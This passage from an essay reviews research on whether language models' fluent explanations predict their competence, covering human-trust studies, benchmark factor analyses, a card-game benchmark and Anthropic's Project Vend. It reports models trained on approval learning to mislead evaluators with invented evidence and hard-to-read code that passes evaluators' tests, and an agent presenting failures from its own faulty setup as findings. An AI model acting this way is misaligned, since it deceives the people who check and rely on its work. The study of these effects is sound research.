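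### Longer explanations, more confident readers

That survey showed people answers, while *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) also showed them explanations. Its 301 participants each read 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 generated the explanations for exam questions, and GPT-4o generated those for trivia.

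The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities the models assigned to their tokens. Internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. The readers' confidence had an AUROC of only 0.59 to 0.60, not much better than guessing. The token probabilities contained information about the models' reliability that the explanations mostly did not convey.

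In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. Across the 40 questions, each participant saw a mix of long explanations (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), short ones (24 to 34 words), and answers with only a statement of how sure the model was (about nine words). Readers were more confident when the text was longer. The answer was the same at every length, so the extra words couldn't make it more accurate, and they didn't help readers judge it either. The AUROC of readers' confidence was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with only the statement of how sure the model was.

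Steyvers and colleagues also report that people overestimated how accurate the models were, but this partly reflects the choice of questions. They picked questions to cover a wide range of model confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. Someone used to a chatbot's ordinary performance would have overestimated the models' accuracy on this set. The choice of questions does less to explain why readers couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones.

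*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026) found the same pattern in a small study. Twenty-eight participants predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions, before and after reading the model's explanation of its original answer. Their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance.

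There is a good counterexample, though. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) gave people questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, with different kinds of help from a model that was right 60% of the time:

| Help received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The model's answer and its own explanation | 72.5% |
| The model's answer and an expert's explanation | 55.5% |
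| The model's answer alone | 48.5% |
| The model's answer and its predicted probabilities | 47.0% |

Readers of the model's explanations beat the model, so they must have rejected some of its wrong answers. They gave these explanations the highest ratings for clarity and trust, and the trust was deserved. The published statistics imply only about 80 participants, so the exact figures are uncertain. A plausible reason for the difference from Steyvers's results is that LSAT questions contain everything needed to answer them, so a reader can check each step of an explanation against the question. Most of Steyvers's participants couldn't do that for an exam question in an unfamiliar subject. His participants gave the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time.

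### Training on approval

Developers reward outputs that people like, so training could teach a model to win approval without being right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two small models that are now well out of date: Llama-2-7B for reading comprehension questions and DeepSeek-Coder-7B for programming.

For the reading questions, the model chose between two answers about a long passage and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained one version on earlier judgements of such arguments, and another on general preferences collected from chatbot users. They had too few human judgements to do the same for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, which resembled how people had checked code in a pilot study. Then 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10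 programming students had ten minutes to judge each program.

| | Evaluators' judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, trained on judgements of arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, trained on general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The training barely improved the models' accuracy, but approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. In the first row, the evaluators did worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions and spent slightly longer on the programs after training than before, so laziness doesn't explain their mistakes. The trained reading model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more believable evidence, in one case statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing. The trained coding model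 wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness, the model became more accurate and misled people far less often when it was wrong. This suggests that the problem came from what they had rewarded before. Their original result is therefore weaker evidence about current models, because developers now train heavily on tasks with verifiable answers. Evaluators also had only three minutes to check a claim against some 5,000 tokens of text, which is very little time.

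Studies from 2025 and 2026 still find that people accept persuasive mistakes, though they don't test whether the training causes this. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators recognised fewer errors as the answers became more plausible and fluent. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants earned money for each correct verdict on a set of answers, exactly half of which were right. Showing them the model's reasoning, or an explanation written afterwards, made them accept more answers, including more wrong ones.

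*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (November 2026) compared models with human persuaders. The humans were better at persuading people of true claims than of false ones, and this advantage was clearer for them than for the models. They did worst when arguing for false claims they believed to be false, and best when arguing for true claims they had initially got wrong. Their listeners were evidently picking up some sign of the truth. A helpful track record made participants more likely to accept later advice from a model, but not from a human. The models' messages were also about four times as long as the humans', and participants rated the models as more persuasive, likeable and reliable.

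### Experts as judges

There is less evidence than one would expect that expertise helps people judge a model's competence. Participants in the Steyvers experiments who rated their own knowledge of a subject above 50% were no better at judging the model's answers in that subject. However, self-rated knowledge is a weak measure of expertise, and the strong chess players who rated GPT-4o's commentary in 2024 gave it high marks for fluency but low marks for correctness.

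Experts also check answers selectively. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), all ten domain experts compared a system's answers with the scientific papers they were about. Only one checked the citations without being asked, and the others noticed wrong citations by accident. Well-formatted citations seem to have reassured the experts, even though they knew the field well enough to doubt them.

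*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) found that fluent reasoning misleads model judges too, so replacing people with a model judge doesn't solve the problem.

### A content-free lecture and a zipper

Psychologists studied similar mistakes about people long before language models existed. In 1973, Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly had a professional actor, introduced as "Dr. Fox", give an entertaining lecture with no real content. They claimed that an expressive speaker could lead students to believe they had learned something significant.

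Peer and Babad repeated the study with the original video in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited* (2014). Students again enjoyed the lecture, but when asked, they didn't think they had learned anything, so the illusion of learning did not replicate. FORRT's *The Doctor Fox Lecture*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists the outcome as mixed.

Expressive delivery can also help students learn. In a later experiment, 207 students watched one of six lectures that varied in content and in how engaging the delivery was. Those who watched the engaging lectures did better on a test, according to the abstract reprinted in *Boys and girls, please open your textbooks to page 69*, a *Discover* magazine blog post.

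The Dr. Fox lecture is a poor precedent for how people judge language models' explanations. The students in the 2014 study could tell that the lecture had no real content. A model's explanation usually makes specific claims, so readers who can't check them don't have an obvious lack of content to warn them. The students also judged how much they had learned, not whether the speaker could do what he was talking about.

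The other classic finding is the illusion of explanatory depth, which Rozenblit and Keil described in 2002. People think they understand how a zipper works until they try to explain it, and then they rate their understanding lower. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, note that adults judge their knowledge of facts, stories and procedures much more accurately, so the illusion applies mostly to causal explanations.

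The basic effect has held up, but researchers disagree about why it occurs. The usual account is that trying to explain how a zipper works shows people the gaps in their knowledge of zippers. Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining something unrelated can also expose the illusion, which that account doesn't predict. A popular extension of the effect came from a study reporting that people's political views became more moderate when they tried to explain how policies work. *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* describes three preregistered replications, with more than 1,000 participants in total, that found none of the key effects.

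This illusion concerns people's judgements of themselves, so it doesn't transfer directly to judging machines, but it helps explain why judging a language model's explanations as we would a person's is misleading. A person who tries to explain a zipper and can't will usually stop, hesitate or admit it, so listeners learn to take a smooth explanation as evidence of understanding. A language model rarely gets stuck, whether or not it understands zippers. The illusion may also affect readers. *Let people fail!* (2024) mentions earlier research in which people overestimated how well they had understood an AI system's explanations, so a fluent explanation could lead readers to overestimate both the model's competence and their own grasp of the subject.

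### Writing off a capable system

People can also underestimate a model by judging its mistakes as they would a person's. We would rightly be alarmed if someone who claimed to be an accountant couldn't count the letters in a short word, but the same failure can be weaker evidence against a model. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1% of competent people and 20% of incompetent ones would make such a mistake. The likelihood ratio is 1/20, so a listener who started at even odds should now put the chance of competence at about 5%. If 15% of capable models and 30% of incapable ones would make the same mistake, the ratio is 1/2, and the chance falls only to 33%. A listener who applied the human figures to the model would wrongly put the chance at about 5%.

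In a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about parenting, Dreyfuss and Raux found that strange errors hurt people's opinion of its ability more than equally useless but understandable ones. Dewey is usually accurate but sometimes answers the wrong question. Someone who asks which car seat to buy might get advice about where to install one, or advice about baby food. Neither answer helps, but a person could more easily have made the first mistake. About 450 parents and expectant parents saw real errors of the understandable kind, and a similar number saw equally useless errors of the strange kind. The strange errors lowered people's opinion of Dewey's ability by 80% more. Afterwards, 39% of the people who saw strange errors chose a link to the chatbot over a link to some articles, compared with 49% of those who saw understandable ones. Very few went on to use the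 chatbot, roughly 6 people in the strange-error group and 15 in the other.

Research on older systems supports this. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) cites a 2006 finding that people underestimate an object detector when it fails on images that look easy to them. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises a 2015 experiment on what psychologists call algorithm aversion: people turned against forecasting algorithms after watching them make forecasts, even when they had seen the algorithm beat a human forecaster.

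The most recent direct test didn't find the expected effect. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. The tool failed on one, three or five attempts, which were either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool and earn $0.50 if it succeeded. The average bid was $0.23 among those who had seen it fail on simple diagrams and $0.25 among those who had seen it fail on complex ones, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

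These results may be compatible. Participants in the diagram study saw ten attempts and a summary of the success rate, which gave them much better evidence of competence than the type of mistake. Dewey's prospective users saw only mistakes. Strange errors and fluent explanations probably affect people's judgments of competence most when they have little other evidence.

### What makes judgements more accurate

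The best-supported remedy is for the model to say how sure it is. In the Steyvers experiments, readers responded sensibly to "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure". When the researchers kept only the responses whose wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, readers' confidence was more accurate and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They still didn't choose better answers themselves, because they could know that an answer was doubtful without knowing the right one.

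That exercise used the model's internal probabilities, which users don't normally see. Models' stated confidence is less reliable. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, tested 54 open-weight models on tasks from psychology, and most models' stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than people's did. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) was somewhat more encouraging, since most of the models it tested predicted better than chance which of 1,140 programming tasks they would solve. Numbers may also help people less than words do. In the LSAT study, showing people the model's predicted probabilities made them no more accurate than showing them only its answer.

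Feedback on results helps, but it doesn't fully correct people's judgments. In the trivia study, participants who learned the true scores adjusted quickly over the first four to six sets and then changed little. After 16 sets, they still rated the more accurate AI systems about 0.6 questions higher than equally accurate people. First impressions can also outlast experience. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), 162 people read a web page that described a model accurately, oversold it or undersold it, and then used the model for three tasks. The gap in their opinions narrowed but didn't close. Changes in their opinions depended on whether the model had met their expectations, but not measurably on how well the work had turned out.

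People also tend to underreact to the failures they see. When the diagram tool's success rate fell from 90% to 50%, its value to a user should have fallen by about 44%, but the average bid fell by only 22%, from $0.27 to $0.21.

Making the system seem less human had a larger effect. Dreyfuss and Raux had people choose 60 times between a person and an AI system for mathematics problems, and told them the result each time. The person was better at easy problems (78% against 66%) and the AI system was better at hard ones (66% against 23%). At the end, each participant divided ten easy and ten hard problems between the two. When the AI system had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% of participants gave it all 20 problems, and 55% divided them correctly. When the researchers presented it as a black box, the figures were 15% and 73%. Compared with the correct division, giving the AI system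 all 20 problems would have lost about one correct answer and giving them all to the person would have lost about four, so underestimating the AI system was the worse mistake in this case.

Other remedies change what the evaluator reads. In the false trust study, one group saw what seems to have been a case both for and against each answer, and it accepted close to 50% of the answers, which was the share that were correct. The result is promising but not conclusive, because someone who guessed at random would also accept half. *Let people fail!* cites an experiment in which making people think for themselves before they took a system's advice ("cognitive forcing") reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did.

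The most drastic option is to hide the explanation. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) recommends this for simulations in which language models play the parts of people, because evaluators struggle to recognise a senseless decision when it comes with a fluent justification. They would judge whether each simulated person's behaviour made sense from the actions alone. Similarly, someone evaluating a model's chess could grade the moves before reading the commentary.

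## Evidence across many models and from long tasks

Models that score well on one test tend to score well on very different ones, which is the best empirical reason to treat skill with words as a sign of wider ability. Epoch AI compared how more than a dozen benchmarks rank the same models. The median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model's rank on a mathematics test therefore predicts its rank on a coding test almost as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test.

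### One number for many tests

The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed a similar pattern in people's test scores and explained it with a single general factor, *g*. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that "general intelligence" in psychology refers to correlations between abilities, not simply their number. So a model's ability to do a hundred things isn't evidence of a common factor, though it might be if those abilities improve together from one model to the next.

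An invented table of six models and three tests shows how to extract such a factor:

| Model | Maths | Law | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 | 10 | 13.3 |
| B | 10 | 20 | 20 | 16.7 |
| C | 30 | 40 | 30 | 33.3 |
| D | 40 | 30 | 40 | 36.7 |
| E | 50 | 50 | 60 | 53.3 |
| F | 60 | 60 | 50 | 56.7 |

*Principal component analysis* puts the columns on the same scale and looks for the weighted sum of them that varies most from model to model. That sum is the first component. The second is the weighted sum that varies most while being uncorrelated with the first, and so on. In this table every pair of tests has the same correlation, 0.886, so the three weights are equal and the first component amounts to the average. When $k$ tests all correlate at $r$, the first component's share of the total variance is

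$$\frac{1+(k-1)r}{k} = \frac{1 + 2 \times 0.886}{3} \approx 0.92$$

A single number per model accounts for 92% of the variance in the table. But someone who used it to choose between E and F for coding would pick the worse model, because F has the higher average although E is better at coding. The same is true of A and B in maths, and of C and D in law.

In real tables of scores, one component accounts for a smaller share of the variance but still dominates. In 2024, Ruan and colleagues found that a single component accounted for about 80% of the variance in language models' scores on standard benchmarks, and Ilić and Gignac found a general factor in the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. Those models and tests are now old. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, written after the release of Gemini 3 in November 2025, used newer benchmarks and found that the first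 component accounted for about half the variance. That component's largest weights were all positive and fairly even, from 0.19 to 0.30. Many models had not taken every test, and the analysis filled the gaps with scores from the most similar models, which may make the pattern look more regular than it is.

A second component was only just distinguishable from noise. It gave positive weights to tasks where a model operates a computer or works through many steps, and negative weights to vision and very hard mathematics. It was named "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models on it were all versions of Claude, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

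Epoch AI describes two worlds that could produce a dominant first component. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers pay to improve all of them. Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, since it looks like the result of one company's priorities.

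If a single underlying ability supports all of a model's skills, an accurate explanation of an obscure subject is a reason to expect good performance in that subject too. If developers have to train each skill separately, the same explanation may show only that they trained the model to explain. Benchmark scores look roughly the same in both cases. Tasks that no developer trained for could help distinguish them, but these are the hardest to find.

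### Models of similar standing

Epoch AI uses the common factor to place models on a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each model $m$ gets an ability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ gets a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $a_b$. A logistic curve then gives the expected score:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

This resembles the Elo formula, with a benchmark in place of the opponent. Two models that never took the same test can be placed on the same scale if other models link the tests. The zero point is arbitrary, as in Elo, and Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

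The index clearly separates model generations. In Epoch AI's list from the summer of 2026, GPT-4 (March 2023) scores 126, with a 90% interval from 121 to 130, and Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) scores 162, with an interval from 159 to 166. The index separates GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which came out five weeks apart, much less clearly. They score 158.7 and 157.7, and their intervals mostly overlap. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the five-point interval around GPT-5.5 equals roughly four months of progress.

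Chess shows how much the answer can depend on which models are in the comparison. Nine models have both an index score and a rating that appeared earlier from the Lichess-based leaderboard. This table uses the highest of those ratings for each:

| Model | Capabilities index | Chess rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 1587 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 523 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.6 | 2178 |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.3 | 1072 |
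| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 1963 |
| o3 | 147.1 | 1334 |
| GPT-4o | 129.4 | −53 |
| GPT-4 | 126.2 | 6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 113.0 | −500 |

Across all nine models, the correlation between the index and chess is 0.82. Among the six reasoning models it is −0.16, or +0.24 without GPT-5.5. These models are not a random sample, and the index score for GPT-3.5 Turbo is for a June 2023 version, which may not be the one that played. Still, the year alone would have been enough to predict safely that a 2026 model would play better chess than a 2023 one. Choosing GPT-5.5 over Gemini 3.1 Pro because of its index score, however, would have meant picking the weaker player by more than 1,600 points.

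Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own correlations. One of its benchmarks includes results for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Rankings can differ more between benchmarks that cover only a year or so of releases.

The index can also hide differences between domains. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts GPT-6 Astra at 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, but on software engineering alone Fable leads by 167 to 164. Success also varies a lot between tasks within one line of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its coding agents succeed without help at 79% of tasks involving monitoring a training run, 35% of those involving launching one, and 25% of those involving writing the code that serves a finished model to users.

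In the most relevant comparison, *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. They graded the results against the standards they set for employees, with 100% meaning that the organisation could hand the task over to the model. In October 2026, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. That is still a failure, since Epoch AI would have rejected or revised all of their work if a person had submitted it.

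The next versions, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, came out within weeks. In November they roughly tied on the index, but Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that Astra averaged 65% on work graded by hand and Fable averaged 17 points more. In October, the previous versions had differed by two points on the index but performed equally well at work.

I would not read too much into the exact size of that gap.

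The October tasks fell into only five categories, so a few tasks can change a model's average considerably. Other tests favour Astra. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own figures, Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional assignments, although Fable's score covered 113 of the 122 tasks. Anyone choosing between two such models needs to test them on the work they will be used for.

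### Answers and explanations

All of these correlations are between one kind of performance and another. Epoch AI's September 2026 list of the 59 benchmarks in the index includes a few that judge writing, research reports or proofs, but most score an answer. Epoch AI's chess puzzles, for example, give credit for the right move, regardless of what the model wrote about it. A common factor across such tests shows that models which answer legal questions well also tend to write working code, but it doesn't directly show that models which explain well also perform well.

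Inferring the accuracy of a model's explanations from the accuracy of its answers is still reasonable, because a model needs many of the same facts to answer a chemistry question and to explain the answer correctly. The chess commentaries that Hebbar and colleagues checked partly fit this. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scores 149.2 on the index, made far more false claims than Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, which score between 154.6 and 156.5. Among those three, however, the models with higher index scores made more false claims.

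The common-factor argument fails for fluency because a common factor can only be found in scores that differ between models. Almost all modern models are fluent, as were the five chess models in the QUEEN study.

The work tasks also produced a confident explanation that was wrong. Hong and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra run a small pilot experiment on other models. Astra set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return any answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A reader who saw only the write-up would have drawn a false conclusion about the models without learning that the setup was faulty.

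### Learning a board game

Running an experiment takes many steps, and a sound plan is of little use if the model carries it out badly. Long games test how well models carry out plans under more controlled conditions. In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026), models repeatedly played Earthborne Rangers, a fairly obscure card game about exploring a wilderness. Epoch AI chose the game because models were unlikely to have memorised it and because it requires very little spatial reasoning.

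The player builds a deck of 24 cards, then spends five in-game days pursuing up to 21 objectives. Creatures and obstacles cause "fatigue", which moves cards from the top of the deck to a separate pile. The day ends when the deck runs out, so the deck is the player's health, remaining time and supply of cards. A good player deals with threats using up few cards before going after an objective.

Each model had the rulebook, a card database and a map, and played either 10 or 30 times. The prompt encouraged the model to take notes and learn from its mistakes in the earlier playthroughs, because only the last fifth counted. Over 30 playthroughs, the scores of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed roughly flat, far below the 20 objectives that an experienced human player reached.

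The models' basic tactics were poor:

| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Expert human | 0.6 | 15 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | 7.7 |
| Random play | 3.5 | 5.3 |

If $f$ is the fatigue per round, the published round counts fit $24/(1+f)$, as though the player used up one card each round in addition to those lost to fatigue. The two models therefore got about half as many rounds as the expert. They also experimented very little with their decks. There were 32 basic types, and some models used the same one in every practice run.

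The models' notes might show whether they knew what they were doing wrong. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that Generality Labs, which audited the benchmark in July, found that the agents left contradictions in their notes uncorrected and often filled the notes with irrelevant anecdotes instead of long-term strategy. Neither the audit findings nor the July report counts how often the notes contained the right lesson about fatigue. Without that count, we can't tell whether a model wrote "deal with threats first" and then ignored it, which would be a case of the execution gap seen in forecasting, or never worked it out, which would be a failure to learn.

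Epoch AI came closer to separating a lack of knowledge from a failure to apply it when it gave the models a guide with all the advice an experienced player could think of. They achieved 2 to 3.5 more objectives but were still well below the expert. So a missing explanation was part of the problem, but most of the gap remained when someone else supplied one. A later guide, which recommended a particular deck and listed the steps to follow, helped more. This is consistent with Ryle's view, since the second guide left the models less to work out about when and how to apply the advice.

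Scores also depend on how the harness manages a model's memory. When the record of the game grows too long, the harness replaces it with a summary, a step called compaction. Epoch AI later found that GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher when compaction happened at 250,000 tokens than when it happened near the model's limit. The difference is about 2.8 objectives, roughly the gain from the first strategy guide. Claude Fable 5, however, scored 11.9 points lower with compaction at 250,000 tokens. Testing every model at one setting could have made a memory problem look like a lack of skill.

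The game's difficulty was also uncertain at first, because the July report relied on one experienced player's recollections. Epoch AI then recruited 15 people to play under conditions similar to the models', and kept the results of the 13 who didn't drop out early. By then the models were improving quickly. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, frontier models have scored above the median human on average and have occasionally matched the best human.

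Part of Astra's large improvement came from a single card that let it avoid much of the fatigue and travel. The best human player had used the same card, and earlier models had played it without exploiting its full potential. Epoch AI considered this approach legitimate but banned the card because it wanted to measure more than whether a model could find one trick. A high score with that card would have been weak evidence that Astra could manage fatigue, however well it explained the subject.

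Models have also begun to learn from practice. Epoch AI measures this by comparing a model's best score in the last two of ten playthroughs with its best score when given only two. In July the difference was close to zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from the extra practice in one setting, and other leading models gained two or three. Epoch AI observed that more capable models also take better notes. This suggests that written lessons and later play may be improving together, though better memory or better play could account for some of the gain.

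### A shop run by Claude

In 2025, Anthropic's Project Vend had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, and the shop lost money.

One episode shows an almost complete dissociation between explaining and acting. Claude was offering a discount to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all its customers. When one of them questioned this, Claude agreed that it was an excellent point, explained the problem correctly, and announced the right remedy, a plan to get rid of discount codes. Within days it was offering the codes again.

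The shop's sales record is consistent with three different failures. Claude may not have understood the economics of discounts. It may have lost track of its decision, since a month of messages is far more than the model could keep in view. Or it may have remembered the plan and given in to the next customer who asked nicely.

In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer Claude models ran the shop, and weeks with a loss became much rarer. But Anthropic had also given the models better tools for tracking stock and customers, and had made them check prices and delivery times before promising anything. Because the model, tools and procedures all changed at once, the improvement can't be credited to any one of them. Anthropic also didn't have a human run the shop through the same Slack channel, with the same customers trying to get free snacks, so there was no human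 baseline for how hard the job was.

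## How to test whether explanation predicts performance

A test of whether explanation predicts performance needs tighter controls than Anthropic's shop had. The same model must produce both explanations and actions for the same problems, and the score for one must not influence the score for the other.

### Items and sessions

The domain needs a standard for correct answers that doesn't depend on how well they are written. Chess moves can be checked with an engine, code with a test suite, and forecasts against what happened. The potemkin study's questions about psychological biases had no such standard.

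The test items should be new, so that the model can't answer from memory. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 38.2% reused material from earlier benchmarks or human exams. Reused items can also be unrepresentative. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that bans calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A good score on it doesn't predict how well a model will handle larger numbers.

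Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026) goes further by not revealing which game the puzzles come from, so developers can't prepare for it. This secrecy also prevents outsiders from inspecting the prompt, the positions or the models' answers.

About 200 positions is a reasonable number, which gives a success rate near 50% a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes running one model on 198 science questions with different prompts and settings. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that wasn't statistically significant.

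Each model should explain each position in one session and choose a move for it in another, with nothing carried over. In a single session, a model can copy its move from its explanation or write an explanation to justify its move, so the two will agree whether or not it understands the position. Many chatbots store information from past conversations, which could make the order matter, so half the positions should start with the explanation and half with the move.

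A smaller set is also worth running within single conversations, again in both orders. If a model plays better after explaining, writing the explanation helps it find the move, and separate sessions will understate how well it would play for a user who asks for both.

A good request for an explanation asks the model to describe what each side threatens and what would happen after two or three named moves, without saying which move is best. Naming moves forces the model to go beyond safe remarks. Asking why a particular move is good would give away the answer, and asking for a recommendation would turn the explanation into a second test of performance.

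Researchers should also give the test to people, because otherwise they can't tell whether a gap between explaining and doing is peculiar to models. *Agentic Large Language Models* points out that such comparisons are often uneven, because human participants get instructions and practice trials that models don't.

### Three separate scores

Fluency raters should see only the text, not the board, the model's name or the move it chose. Different people should use chess tools to check the accuracy of each claim, working from a plain list so that fluent writing doesn't sway them. They shouldn't know which model wrote the claims or whether it found the right move. A program can score the moves against the engine.

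Blinding matters because one good quality can influence how a rater judges everything else. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, cite an early example from the psychologist Edward Thorndike, who found a correlation of 0.63 between ratings of teachers' intelligence and ratings of their voices, which he thought unreasonably high. A rater who scores a model's fluency and accuracy together could easily produce the same sort of correlation.

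### Do the scores measure different things?

Every test score mixes the trait the tester wants to measure with effects of the method used to measure it. To separate them, Campbell and Fiske proposed measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and calculating the correlation between every pair of scores.

A 1934 study of schoolchildren shows how ratings can mislead. Classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but their ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings more likely reflected a general impression of each child than a real link between courtesy and honesty.

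Here is an invented table for chess. An engine scores the moves and a grammar checker scores the prose. A model judge also scores both the moves and the prose, after reading the games and the player's commentary. The numbers in brackets are each measure's correlation with a repeat of itself.

| | Skill (engine) | Prose (checker) | Skill (judge) | Prose (judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill (engine) | (0.90) | | | |
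| Prose (checker) | 0.15 | (0.85) | | |
| Skill (judge) | 0.35 | 0.40 | (0.80) | |
| Prose (judge) | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.70 | (0.85) |

Campbell and Fiske's first requirement is that two measures of the same trait should clearly agree. The two skill measures do agree somewhat, at 0.35. That figure should also be higher than the correlations between measures that share neither trait nor method, which are both 0.40 here, so the skill measures fail. Ideally it should also beat the correlations between different traits measured by the same method, and the judge's marks for skill and prose correlate at 0.70. (A final requirement, that the traits should be related in the same pattern whatever the method, needs at least three traits.)

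The two measures of chess skill correlate less with each other than either does with the judge's score for prose. A tester who got this result should suspect the measures before drawing any conclusion about fluent models. The most likely cause is the judge, which seems to be scoring the play based on the commentary.

Campbell and Fiske also warn that when two measures disagree, both may be bad, or the trait may not be a single thing. Chess skill could be more than one trait, since GPT-5.6 Sol looked much stronger on puzzles than in whole games. If so, the tester should report puzzle skill and game skill separately.

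Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied the same logic to 53 models and 56 benchmarks. In one analysis of benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal to answer, those with the same kind of scoring tended to rank the models alike, and this effect was about twice as strong as the effect of measuring the same concept. When they grouped the benchmarks only by whether a model judge scored them, measuring the same concept no longer predicted closer agreement. So if a model judge scores both the explanations and the performance, the two may correlate because of the judge.

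### Comparing models

For someone choosing between models, the relevant figure is the correlation coefficient $r$ between each model's average explanation accuracy and its performance, calculated as it was for QUEEN and its four rivals. It needs a confidence interval. The usual method converts $r$ to a quantity whose error is easier to calculate:

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{95\% interval for } z: \; z \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

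where $n$ is the number of models. The ends of the interval are then converted back with $r = (e^{2z}-1)/(e^{2z}+1)$.

In the QUEEN study, structural coherence had the highest correlation with playing strength across all five models, at 0.88, which gives a Fisher $z$ of about 1.38. With five models, the 95% margin is 1.96/√2, or about 1.39, so the interval for $z$ runs from about 0 to 2.8. The corresponding interval for $r$ is about 0 to 0.99, so even a correlation of 0.88 is compatible with almost no link.

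More models narrow the interval slowly. These are the intervals for an observed correlation of 0.6:

| Number of models | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 5 | −0.60 to 0.97 |
| 10 | −0.05 to 0.89 |
| 30 | 0.31 to 0.79 |
| 53 | 0.39 to 0.75 |

These figures are optimistic because they are based on the assumption that the models are independent. Three versions of Claude, for example, share much of their training and will tend to resemble one another. Desai and colleagues, whose 53 models came from 31 families, accounted for this by resampling whole families when they calculated their intervals. Many researchers skip such calculations, and only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

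### Comparing one model's answers

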